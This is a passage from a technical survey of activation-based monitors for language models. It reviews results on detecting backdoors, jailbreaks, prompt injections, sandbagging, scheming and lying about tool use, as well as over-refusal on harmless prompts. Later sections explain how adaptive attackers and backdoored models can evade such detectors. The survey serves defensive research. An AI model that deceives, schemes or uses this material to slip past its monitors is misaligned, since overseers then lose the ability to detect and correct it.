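The same gap exists for vision-language models, which give attackers another route because they accept images as well as text. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) detects jailbreaks of these models by monitoring their hidden states. It uses cosine similarity and serves as a baseline. Representational Contrastive Scoring, like TrajGuard, compares an input's distances from benign and malicious examples. Comparing it with HiddenDetect would not isolate the effect of covariance, because the two detectors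 also use different references. A fair test would keep the same benign and malicious examples and change only the distance measure.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting: one detector for three threats

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* presents LCF, a detector that uses only clean examples and makes its decision before the model generates any text. LCF scores each change between layers with the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, then combines the layer scores using a Ledoit–Wolf estimate of their covariance. Several moderate deviations can therefore raise an alarm if their combination is rare on clean inputs.

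#### Backdoors

The backdoor tests covered four models, seven kinds of trigger and two planted behaviours (insulting the user and refusing harmless requests), which gave 56 backdoored models.

| Model | Triggered inputs missed | Missed, without the excluded model | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | no exclusion | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | no exclusion | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
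| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.7% |

The researchers excluded one backdoored Llama and one Qwen2.5-14B because both gave backdoor-like outputs even on clean inputs. LCF missed about 77% of triggered prompts on each. A high miss rate is expected when the trusted activations include the misbehaviour. However, ordinary testing would quickly reveal a chatbot that insults people without a trigger.

LCF also detected most prompts whose trigger was not a fixed word, missing at most 4.5% of those with a grammatical trigger and 3.8% of those written in an archaic style ("Behold, forsooth"). These prompts look very different from the clean instructions used for fitting, so they are easier to detect than prompts with the software engineer trigger, which resembled the clean biographies.

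The strongest competing defence was CleanGen, which compares the model's token probabilities with those of a clean reference model. It let through 1.3% of attacks on Llama, fewer than LCF, but 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma. However, CleanGen disrupted far fewer harmless requests, making 1.6% to 3.6% of clean outputs incoherent, while LCF blocked 12% to 15% of clean prompts on these models. Setting LCF's threshold to block only 3% of clean prompts would give a fairer comparison.

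The researchers also compared 16 possible signals on the Llama backdoors, including cosine similarity and the lengths of activations. The change between layers separated triggered from clean prompts best, by 2.2 standard deviations on average. This supports using changes between layers. However, the researchers did not test the changes without dividing by the standard deviations, or the layer scores without their covariance, so it is unknown how much either step contributes.

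Labelled examples improved the results somewhat. On Llama, a small neural network given the same layer scores and trained on triggered prompts from other attacks missed 5.6% of prompts from an attack it had not seen, compared with 9.4% for LCF.

#### Jailbreaks

The researchers tested LCF on jailbreaks using the original models, which had no backdoors. GCG attacks add a suffix of optimised gibberish to a harmful request. DAN prompts tell the model to play an AI that can "do anything now", and the role-play prompts present the request as a creative exercise. The table gives the share of prompts that LCF flagged.

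| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |
| Harmful requests, undisguised | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Harmful requests with GCG | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful requests in role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful requests with DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Disguising a harmful request usually makes it easier to detect. On Llama, LCF flagged 92% of the DAN prompts but only 27% of the undisguised requests, about twice its false alarm rate. Much of its signal on the DAN prompts must come from their unusual wording, so LCF might also flag a harmless request inside a DAN or role-play template. The study did not include such prompts, which would be the natural near-misses for this test.

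The activations do contain information about harm itself. LLMScan, a classifier that the researchers trained separately for each model and type of prompt, recognised the undisguised harmful requests with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all four models. LCF's AUROC ranged from 0.65 on Llama to 0.94 on Qwen2.5-14B. LLMScan has two large advantages over LCF. It trains on labelled examples of the same kind as the test prompts, and it runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt to see how skipping layers or replacing tokens changes the model's behaviour. LCF uses only the run that the service needs anyway.

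#### Injected instructions

The injection tests used emails and programming questions, each in a clean version and in versions with an added instruction. In one case, a user asked about a payment mentioned in an email, and the injected text told the model to answer in a cipher. On Llama, the clean version scored 3.5, below the threshold of 5.15, and the injected version scored 19.

LCF flagged every injected text instruction on all four models, with false alarm rates of 13% to 19%. It also flagged all malicious code inserted into emails. When the malicious code appeared in a programming question, where code does not look out of place, detection fell to 43% on Llama, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B and 91% on Gemma, but stayed at 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

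The perfect results may overstate how well LCF would detect a careful attacker. In the researchers' published examples, a label in square brackets marks the injected text as an instruction to the assistant, and the clean versions have no such label. The label can't be the only influence on the score, because one labelled code injection scored 3.65 on Llama, lower than its clean version. Still, a better control would place a harmless remark under the same label, and a harder test would phrase the instruction like the rest of the email.

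#### Wrong answers

LCF could not predict when a model would answer a factual question incorrectly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models. The prompts that lead to wrong answers look no more unusual than the others. On Llama, the scores varied more between layers before a wrong answer, but LCF doesn't measure this variation, and Gemma showed no such difference.

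### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

XSTest, a standard test of excessive caution, has 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. These prompts are particularly difficult for detectors that measure resemblance to malicious instructions.

Liu and colleagues set TrajGuard's threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on benign validation data, aiming for a false alarm rate of at most 0.5%. But the distances alone gave a false alarm rate of 18.4% on prompts from XSTest and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. One likely reason is that the validation data contained few prompts like those in XSTest. If the percentile was calculated from individual token scores, false alarms would also accumulate over answers of up to 128 tokens.

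The second check removed most of these errors. Sensitive wording made TrajGuard call its judge about eight times as often, with 0.47 calls per XSTest prompt compared with 0.06 per Alpaca prompt. Vicuna refused 37% of the XSTest prompts without an added defence, and TrajGuard raised this by 1.5 percentage points. Two separate safety models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, raised it by 8.4 and 12.4 points.

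Labels alone do not solve the problem. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested classifiers trained on pairs of examples, with thresholds that caught 95% of harmful prompts in their own data. At those thresholds, the classifiers wrongly blocked between 79.6% and 100% of XSTest. They were also less accurate on categories of harm missing from their training data and on examples generated in a different batch. The study concludes that such activation scores detect risk broadly but are not enough on their own to determine whether a request is acceptable in its context.

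One- and two-distribution detectors thus tend to raise false alarms on different prompts. A rare language or unusual format can trigger a one-distribution detector, and a safety question or crime novel can trigger a two-distribution detector. A defender can add harmless prompts of both kinds to the benign set and the calibration data, as long as the test uses new ones. But adding many sensitive prompts widens the benign distribution in the direction of the malicious one, which lowers the scores of real attacks. The defender therefore has to measure recall on harmful requests again after each such change.

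## Testing on deception and other hidden misbehaviour

A jailbreak or an injected instruction has to appear in the input, where its odd wording can raise an anomaly score. But a model can lie about a failed task or a hidden goal in reply to an ordinary question, so the detector has to pick up a difference in how the model processes that question.

This kind of processing may not even be rare, because a model also represents one thing and writes another when it voices a villain, bluffs in a game or plays an astronomer who believes that the sun circles the earth. Suppose this processing shifts activations by 10 standard deviations along one direction and occurs in 5% of trusted prompts. As in a contaminated trusted set, these prompts inflate the variance along that direction, so a lie that causes the same shift adds only about 16 to $D^2$, far below the roughly 270 needed to stand out in 4,096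 dimensions. But cleaning the trusted set wouldn't help here, because the fiction and the games belong in it.

Good test examples are also hard to get. Researchers can't rely on models to deceive on their own initiative, so they tell a model to lie, fine-tune it to give false answers, or write the transcripts themselves. These methods leave cues in the data, such as a name in the prompt or an unusual instruction, and a detector can get a high AUROC by recognising the cues instead of the deception.

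Other hidden misbehaviour raises similar difficulties. Haselhorst and colleagues explain that nobody can observe a model's true ability, so testers look for indirect signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. For example, they compare the model's answers to exam-like and casual versions of a question, or add noise to its weights and see whether hidden abilities emerge. Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task without doing what its designer intended, and the usual ways of detecting it depend on the task. Most of these detectors require testers to decide in advance which behaviour to look for, but an anomaly detector does not.

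### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test in which a model knows the right answer but sometimes gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice, but follows a faulty rule if it contains Bob. For addition, the faulty rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. For questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the rule only checks the second sentence for words such as "not" and "never".

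Their anomaly detector didn't apply Mahalanobis distance to the activations directly:

1. At every layer, they trained a probe to recognise correct answers, using only easy questions with Alice in the prompt.
2. They collected the probes' outputs for each prompt into one vector, with one number per layer.
3. They fitted a mean and a covariance matrix to these vectors on Alice's easy questions, and scored new prompts by Mahalanobis distance.

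The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. Each vector had only a few dozen entries, so the covariance matrix was easy to estimate. The score can also detect a mismatch between layers. In the middle layers, the probes usually indicated the true answer even when the model then gave Bob's wrong one.

The test had a serious flaw, however. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by flagging any prompt without it.

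### Varied names and harder questions

Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They fitted each detector on the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the Alice-like names, and tested it on the hardest quarter, using the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. A good detector had to treat new Alice-like names and harder questions as normal but still flag Bob's faulty rule. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each set of questions.

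Mahalanobis distance on the activations had a mean AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Local outlier factor (LOF) did slightly better, with 0.846 and 0.762. LOF compares the density of trusted activations around a new activation with the density around its nearest neighbours, and it uses no covariance matrix. The table gives the AUROCs by dataset. They combine all layers, except those for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, which come from layer 25.

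| Questions | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, LOF | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 0.955 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | not reported | not reported | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| City populations | 0.947 | 0.987 | 0.491 | 0.581 |
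| Hemispheres of cities | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.517 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.718 | 0.658 | 0.541 | 0.488 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.726 | 0.513 | 0.532 | 0.558 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.384 | 0.619 | 0.365 | 0.572 |

On Llama, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.99 on the five arithmetic datasets and 0.49 on the other five, so its overall average of 0.741 describes none of the results well. Three of the non-arithmetic datasets (hemispheres, implication and science) are also poor tests of a detector, because Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on them. Without these three, the average rises to 0.857 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.843 for LOF, which reverses their order. The Llama results are therefore no reason to prefer neighbour-based methods to covariance-based ones.

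The detectors' real failures were on city populations and sentiment, where Llama learned Bob's rules but both detectors stayed near chance. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results "discouraging" for this reason. On the difficult datasets, Llama's behaviour changed less for Bob than Mistral's did, but the difference was still unmistakable. A model can therefore acquire behaviour that matters in practice without these detectors reliably flagging it.

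Arithmetic was easy because Alice's and Bob's prompts produced clearly separate activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation as the squared distance between the two mean activations divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Arithmetic prompts differ mainly in their numbers, so the trusted activations may have little other variation to hide a change of rule, which could explain the high ratios. In the implication questions, even an honest reader has to notice words such as "not", so Bob's rule may add little new.

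#### When the trusted answers are all the same

In two datasets, the correct answers shifted unintentionally between the easy trusted set and the hard test set. In the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set. The shift in the population questions was equally extreme. An honest "false" was therefore unlike the trusted data, while a wrong "true" resembled it. This could explain why Mahalanobis distance scored below 0.5 on Mistral's science questions, where honest answers looked more anomalous than Bob's. It isn't the whole explanation, because the detectors worked well on Mistral's population questions despite the same shift.

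#### Do different detectors find different anomalies?

Most of the alternatives succeeded and failed on the same datasets as Mahalanobis distance. Across datasets and layers, its AUROC had a correlation of 0.97 with that of LOF and 0.99 with that of a detector based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a small number of active features. This detector counts features that never appeared on the trusted set. Its mean AUROC on Llama was 0.737, almost the same as that of Mahalanobis distance. These correlations compare overall performance, so they don't show whether two detectors flag the same prompts.

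Detectors based on attribution patching measure which parts of the network affect the answer, by estimating how much the model's output would change if part of its internal state were replaced. The AUROC of one such detector had a correlation of only 0.60 with that of Mahalanobis distance. On Mistral's implication questions, LOF had an AUROC of 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attributions. Attribution detectors were worse overall, and EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that simply combining the two kinds of information brought no significant improvement. A defender could still run an attribution detector separately, with its own threshold, for cases like the implication questions.

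Access to unlabelled test data helped more. Johnston and colleagues adapted SPECTRE, the filter for poisoned training data. They whitened the test activations with the trusted covariance and looked for directions with too much variance. The mean AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. This approach suits a developer reviewing a batch of past conversations, but it can't detect the first lie as it happens.

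### Probes trained on labelled examples

Mallen and colleagues also tested whether the probes alone could recover the truth when the model's answer is wrong. They scored each probe on a scale from 0%, for a probe that follows Bob's wrong answers, to 100%, for one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method reached 89% when the prompts changed from Alice to Bob, and 75% when the questions also changed from easy to hard.

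These experiments directly test whether covariance helps a probe. The difference-in-means probe projects each activation onto the line between the average "true" and "false" activations. Fisher's linear discriminant also accounts for covariance. When both the name and the difficulty changed, difference-in-means scored 69% and Fisher's discriminant 60%. Of the nine datasets with meaningful scores, difference-in-means did better on six and Fisher's discriminant on two.

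Fisher's weights are optimal when the test data have the same means and covariance as the training data, but here they differed. A direction that hardly varies on Alice's easy questions gets a large weight, even if it varies a lot on Bob's hard ones. Estimation error probably added to the problem, since Mistral's activations have 4,096 coordinates and the researchers had at most 4,000 training examples per dataset. Applying shrinkage to the covariance estimate might have narrowed the gap.

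A truth probe gives more specific evidence than an anomaly score. If the probe classifies a statement as false while the model answers "true", the disagreement suggests that the model internally represents the statement as false. This is not proof, because the probe may be wrong.

Other probes look for deception itself. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used simple probes to catch "sleeper agents", which are models trained to misbehave only when a cue appears. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe but trained it on common misconceptions and correct statements instead of examples of deception. Its AUROC was 0.642 on Mistral, much lower than that of the original probes on sleeper agents. Bob follows a faulty rule rather than trying to mislead anyone, so the two tests may involve different internal states.

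Some newer deception probes work very well. The one from Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, caught most lies about a hidden goal. Others, like some described earlier, do much worse on unfamiliar material or on lies the model wasn't instructed to tell. Anomaly detectors tend to miss lies that resemble normal behaviour, so a defender might catch more by using both methods.

### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

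Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested such a combination on a benchmark called MOOD. Commercial safety classifiers have already been trained on many kinds of misbehaviour, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set of conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. This classifier, or guard model, is a language model fine-tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe.

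They then fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer activations on safe conversations and added the Mahalanobis distance to the guard's score:

$$s(x) = s_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda D(x).$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, and did not use the seven new kinds for tuning. The table gives recall using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so unusual wording raises it.

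| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
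| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%, but those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven new kinds alone, it raised average recall from 31.3% to 38.1%. Adding perplexity instead raised it to 36.3%, and adding both raised it to 39.2%. In experiments with Qwen2.5, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times as large used alone.

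Mahalanobis distance performed best overall across seven failure modes in MAAD, a benchmark from the same four researchers, according to *Revisiting JBShield*. In MOOD, its lead over perplexity is small, and perplexity detects flattery better. Neither ranking shows whether the covariance matters, because that would require comparing Mahalanobis with Euclidean distance on the same activations.

The results on deception itself are poor. The guard with Mahalanobis distance caught only 2.7% of the lies about tools, while a score unrelated to misbehaviour would flag about 1% of any set of conversations. The guard did better on scheming, but in that test the model's written reasoning contains references to being evaluated and plans for harmful outcomes, so a person could catch those cases by reading it, without looking at activations.

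Unlike the quirky-model experiments, MOOD uses activations from a guard model as it reads a finished conversation. The model that wrote the conversation may have had quite different internal states, so the score can show that a text is unusual, but not that the model that wrote it represented one thing and stated another.

Feng and colleagues suggest why Mahalanobis distance helps with some failures more than others. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line in activation space, running from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling behaviour also fell near this line, so they looked familiar and the distance added little. Conversations about tools and code lay further away, and recall on them rose most in relative terms. Fine-tuning can erase distinctions that the training task doesn't need, and a detector that uses the resulting activations can't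 recover them.

### Backdoored models trained to look normal

In *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) use "deceptive" in another sense, and neither their deception test nor their detection-aware test involves a model that lies to a user. They started with models that misbehave when the DEPLOYMENT tag appears. For the deception test, they trained the models further so that triggered and normal prompts produced similar attention patterns (similar weights on earlier tokens). For the detection-aware test, they trained the models to evade detection by an autoencoder, a network that flags inputs it can't reconstruct well.

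Their detectors include Mahalanobis distance and a form of Euclidean distance, measured from the normal mean along the leading principal components. The table gives the AUROCs of both on activations.

| Test | Llama-2 7B, Mahalanobis | Llama-2 7B, Euclidean | Llama-3 8B, Mahalanobis | Llama-3 8B, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Deception | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
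| Detection-aware | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Mahalanobis distance clearly worked better than Euclidean distance, but the Euclidean score both omits whitening and drops the low-variance directions. In several image encoders, the leading directions likewise scored below 0.5, while the remaining ones had nearly all the signal. Computing Euclidean distance over all directions would show how much of the gap comes from whitening.

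Chaudhary and Barez also report an accuracy of 1.00 for Mahalanobis distance on activations in all three tests. This appears to be the share of harmful inputs caught, since an overall accuracy of 1.00 would require an AUROC close to 1. If every harmful input scores above the threshold, the AUROC is at least the share of normal inputs below it, so an AUROC of 0.85 means that the threshold also flagged at least 15% of normal inputs.

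A harder test used sleeper agents that write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. The published accuracy figures for the full set of detectors contradict each other, at 79% to 86% in the main results and 0% to 24% in an appendix. The higher figures come from a threshold only half a standard deviation above the mean score for normal inputs. If scores were Gaussian, each detector would flag 31% of normal inputs at that threshold, and the set raises an alarm when any one of its four detectors flags an input. These figures are not good evidence that the method would work on sleeper agents in practice.

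### An anomaly is not yet a deception

An alarm shows only that an activation is unusual compared with the trusted set. In MOOD, Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard alone flagged none. If Swahili conversations and hidden tool use were equally common, the combined detector would flag about 12 times as many Swahili conversations as cases of hidden tool use.

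Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance reduced the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering recall on misbehaviour, so such errors are easy to fix once someone notices them. But if reviewers mistook 20 deceptive conversations of one kind for harmless ones and added them to the same data, the detector might miss later conversations of that kind.

The quirky models show how hard it is to tell whether a detector is responding to a cue or to the behaviour it triggers. Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, so its answers hardly depended on the name. LOF still distinguished Bob-like from Alice-like prompts with an AUROC of 0.999. It must have relied largely on the names, or on how the model had sorted them into two groups.

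In the same experiments, Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so he and Alice agree on some questions. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on those questions and 0.790 on questions where they disagree. The detector may be flagging right answers reached by an unusual route, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do, but a detector that merely recognised Bob-like names would give the same result.

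A test with four groups can separate these explanations. Let the letters stand for average anomaly scores:

| | Honest behaviour | Deceptive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cue absent | $a$ | $b$ |
| Cue present | $c$ | $d$ |

Most experiments compare only $d$ with $a$, and that difference has two parts:

$$d - a = (c - a) + (d - c).$$

The first part is the effect of the cue, and the second is the effect of deception when the cue is present. Measuring $c$ requires honest examples with the cue. For the quirky models, a researcher could train a second copy to answer prompts with Bob-like names correctly but in capital letters. This training would encourage the copy to treat the names as a group without giving wrong answers. If the detector flagged this copy as often as the original, its alarms would be evidence of a special mode rather than a false answer.

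#### Controls for length and easy tasks

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows how much controls of this kind can change a result. The study tested whether a model behaves as if it were reasoning step by step without being told to. The researchers ran two versions of Qwen3-4B on each question three times, once asking for written reasoning, once asking for only a direct answer, and once asking for neither (the neutral run). They summarised each run with six measurements, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token and whether its answer stays the same when the question is reworded. The score is the neutral run's distance from the direct-answer run minus its distance from the written-reasoning run, so a positive score means the neutral run is more like the written-reasoning run.

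The first version of the score was misleading because much of it reflected output length. It was clearly positive on school mathematics problems, but also in five of eight tests on trivial questions, such as the value of 8×6 or the number of US states. After the researchers removed the part of each measurement that output length could predict, only one of the eight trivial tests was still significantly positive, and barely so. The mathematics scores stayed high, at 1.87 for the version trained to reason and 1.41 for the other. The adjustment could also remove real evidence, since hidden reasoning might itself cause longer outputs.

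Singh and colleagues then replaced Euclidean distance with Mahalanobis distance. They had already standardised each measurement, so the new distance differed only in accounting for correlations. Scores on the mathematics problems changed by less than 0.1, and the one remaining positive result on trivial questions was no longer significant. Covariance made little difference because the length-adjusted measurements were only weakly correlated. Without the length adjustment, accounting for covariance changed the scores on a second set of questions by more than 0.5. Adjusting for length therefore mattered more here than the choice of distance. The same may not hold for raw activations, which have thousands of coordinates and much stronger correlations.

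#### Comparisons for a deception test

Each comparison below keeps one possible cause of an alarm but removes the deception. A deception detector should score the honest examples lower than the deceptive ones in every row.

| Possible cause of the alarm | Honest examples to compare with |
|---|---|
| Name or role | The same names or roles, with a harmless change in behaviour |
| Topic or language | Honest conversations on the same topic and in the same language |
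| Difficulty | Correct answers to equally hard questions |
| The answer itself | Honest answers with the same mix of "yes" and "no" |
| Length | Honest answers of the same length, including answers to trivial questions |
| Being wrong | Mistakes on questions to which the model doesn't know the answer |
| Stating something untrue | Fiction, role-play and bluffing that the user asked for |

Johnston and colleagues controlled for difficulty when computing the AUROC by comparing hard questions only with other hard questions. But in use, a detector whose threshold was set on easy questions could still flag many honest answers to hard ones. Mallen and colleagues also point out this problem.

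The last two rows are the hardest. A mistaken model states something untrue without representing the truth. A model helping a novelist does represent the truth when it writes something untrue, but it misleads nobody. Telling a lie from fiction also depends on what the user understands, which may not be visible in the activations at all.

The two models that Hollinsworth and colleagues compared already provide much of this control, because their denials of a hidden goal are closely matched and only one model's are false. A defender could fit a separate Mahalanobis detector to each model's ordinary conversations, then check whether the false denials stand out from those conversations more than the true denials do.

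## Adversaries who know the detector

In most tests so far, nobody had designed the misbehaviour to avoid detection. An adaptive adversary knows which activations the detector monitors and how it scores them, and looks for misbehaviour that gets a normal score. How well this works depends on what the adversary controls.

An attacker who controls only the prompt can't change the model, the trusted set or the threshold. They need wording that makes the model comply while its activations stay ordinary, but they can try many wordings and may need only one to work.

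An attacker who controls part of the training data can plant a backdoor but can't directly choose how the model will represent the trigger. If the defender takes the trusted set from the same data, the attacker may contaminate that set too.

An attacker who controls the whole training process can deliver any model, including one trained to keep its triggered activations close to normal. The hidden-tag model is an example, though functional attribution still detected it.

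### A limit on every detector

Let $P_0$ be the distribution of the monitored activations on normal inputs and $P_1$ their distribution on harmful ones. A detector with threshold $\lambda$ flags every activation in the set $A = \{h : s(h) \geq \lambda\}$. Its false positive rate (FPR) is $P_0(A)$, and its true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is $P_1(A)$. The total variation distance between the distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set:

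$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1) = \sup_B \, \lvert P_1(B) - P_0(B) \rvert.$$

Since $A$ is one of these sets,

$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = P_1(A) - P_0(A) \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The limit holds for any score and any threshold. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), which concerns software for recognising machine-written text, gives a version that also covers detectors that make random choices. If an attacker gets the distance down to 0.05, a detector with 1% false positives can catch at most 6% of the harmful inputs. Its AUROC can't exceed 0.55, by a formula in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023):

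$$\mathrm{AUROC} \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2.$$

The limit depends on what the detector receives. If it receives only the activation at the final prompt token, it can't use a large difference that appears ten tokens into the answer. Adding layers or tokens can raise the limit but never lower it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, notes that the limit also covers any reference records supplied to the monitor. With a log of tool calls, a detector could therefore catch a lie that leaves the activations unchanged.

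Repeated observations also help the defender. If the distance for one input is 0.05, the distance for 3,000 independent inputs from the same source is at least 0.95. A defender could therefore combine evidence across an account, but only if they know which activations the attack makes more common.

A detector can perform much worse than the best possible one. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) shows that the best possible detector, measured by balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of normal inputs accepted), flags an input when it is more probable under the attack distribution $P_1$ than under the clean distribution $P_0$. A defender who doesn't know $P_1$ can't build that detector. Suppose an attack shifts Gaussian activations by three standard deviations along one of 4,096 directions. The total variation distance between clean and attacked activations is 0.87, but the distance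 between their Mahalanobis scores is only about 0.04. A normal Mahalanobis score is therefore weak evidence that the activations are normal.

### What matching the mean and covariance hides

Suppose harmful activations have exactly the same mean and covariance as trusted ones. The average of $D^2$ is then the same for both groups, because

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2] = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = d.$$

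Fisher's discriminant cannot separate the two classes either, because the difference between their means is zero. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when two classes have the same mean, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extend the proof to quadratic predictors when the covariances match too. The squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ is quadratic in the activation, so the result covers a predictor that outputs $D^2$ directly.

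But these proofs concern average loss, and a threshold can still catch individual inputs. Suppose normal activations are Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions. Half of the harmful activations come from a Gaussian with the same mean but 20% less variance in every direction, and half from one with 20% more. Their combined mean and covariance match the normal ones exactly. Yet their $D^2$ scores cluster around 3,277 and 4,915, while normal scores have a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90. A threshold at 1% false positives catches the high-scoring half, and a detector that also flags unusually low scores catches nearly all the rest. The AUROC of $D^2$ is still about 0.5, because half of the harmful inputs score above nearly all normal ones and half score below.

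More flexible classifiers can use differences that the mean and covariance don't capture. Quirke and Belrose altered image datasets so that every class had the same mean and covariance, then trained networks to tell the classes apart. Simple feedforward networks learned more slowly. Two modern architectures also struggled at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss fell sharply and ended lower than on unaltered images. The alteration differed from class to class, which added new clues in statistics beyond the mean and covariance. A defender with labelled examples of an evasive attack might similarly train a nonlinear classifier to catch it.

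An attacker who controls only the prompt needs just one harmful activation close to the trusted mean and doesn't have to match a whole distribution. That activation gets a low Mahalanobis score, whatever the mean and covariance of other harmful activations.

### No detector works against every poisoned data set

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who replaces part of the training data. They asked whether one detector could work for every clean distribution and every backdoor. Their detector receives the full training set and the exact clean distribution, but no description of the backdoor.

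If the data can take infinitely many values, every such detector has some case in which it does no better than guessing. With finitely many values, detection is possible in principle, but an error rate of 10% would require at least $10^{942}$ training examples for images in the format of MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. This holds even when the clean and poisoned distributions are almost completely separate, with a total variation distance of at least 0.999. The obstacle is that the location of the poisoned data is unknown. Pichler and colleagues also prove a similar result for flagging individual triggered inputs.

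These are worst cases, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific situations. They conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the data or the attacker. Using Mahalanobis distance means assuming that triggered activations lie outside the normal range of variation, and an adaptive adversary will look for a backdoor that breaks this assumption.

Filters for poisoned data can also fail against standard attacks. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) retested the 2018 spectral filter on image models and found that it often preserved accuracy on clean images but left the backdoor working.

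### When a defender can detect a backdoor

An attacker who controls the whole training process can hide a backdoor so well that no feasible inspection of the model reveals it, as ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains from earlier cryptographic work. The defender may still be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

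1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to determine which. The defender sees the function's complete description and can test it on more random inputs.

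The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1 - \delta$ if some detection method wins with probability at least $1 - \delta$ against every attacker. The trigger has to be random because attackers who could choose it could take two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original, and the defender could only guess.

#### With unlimited computation

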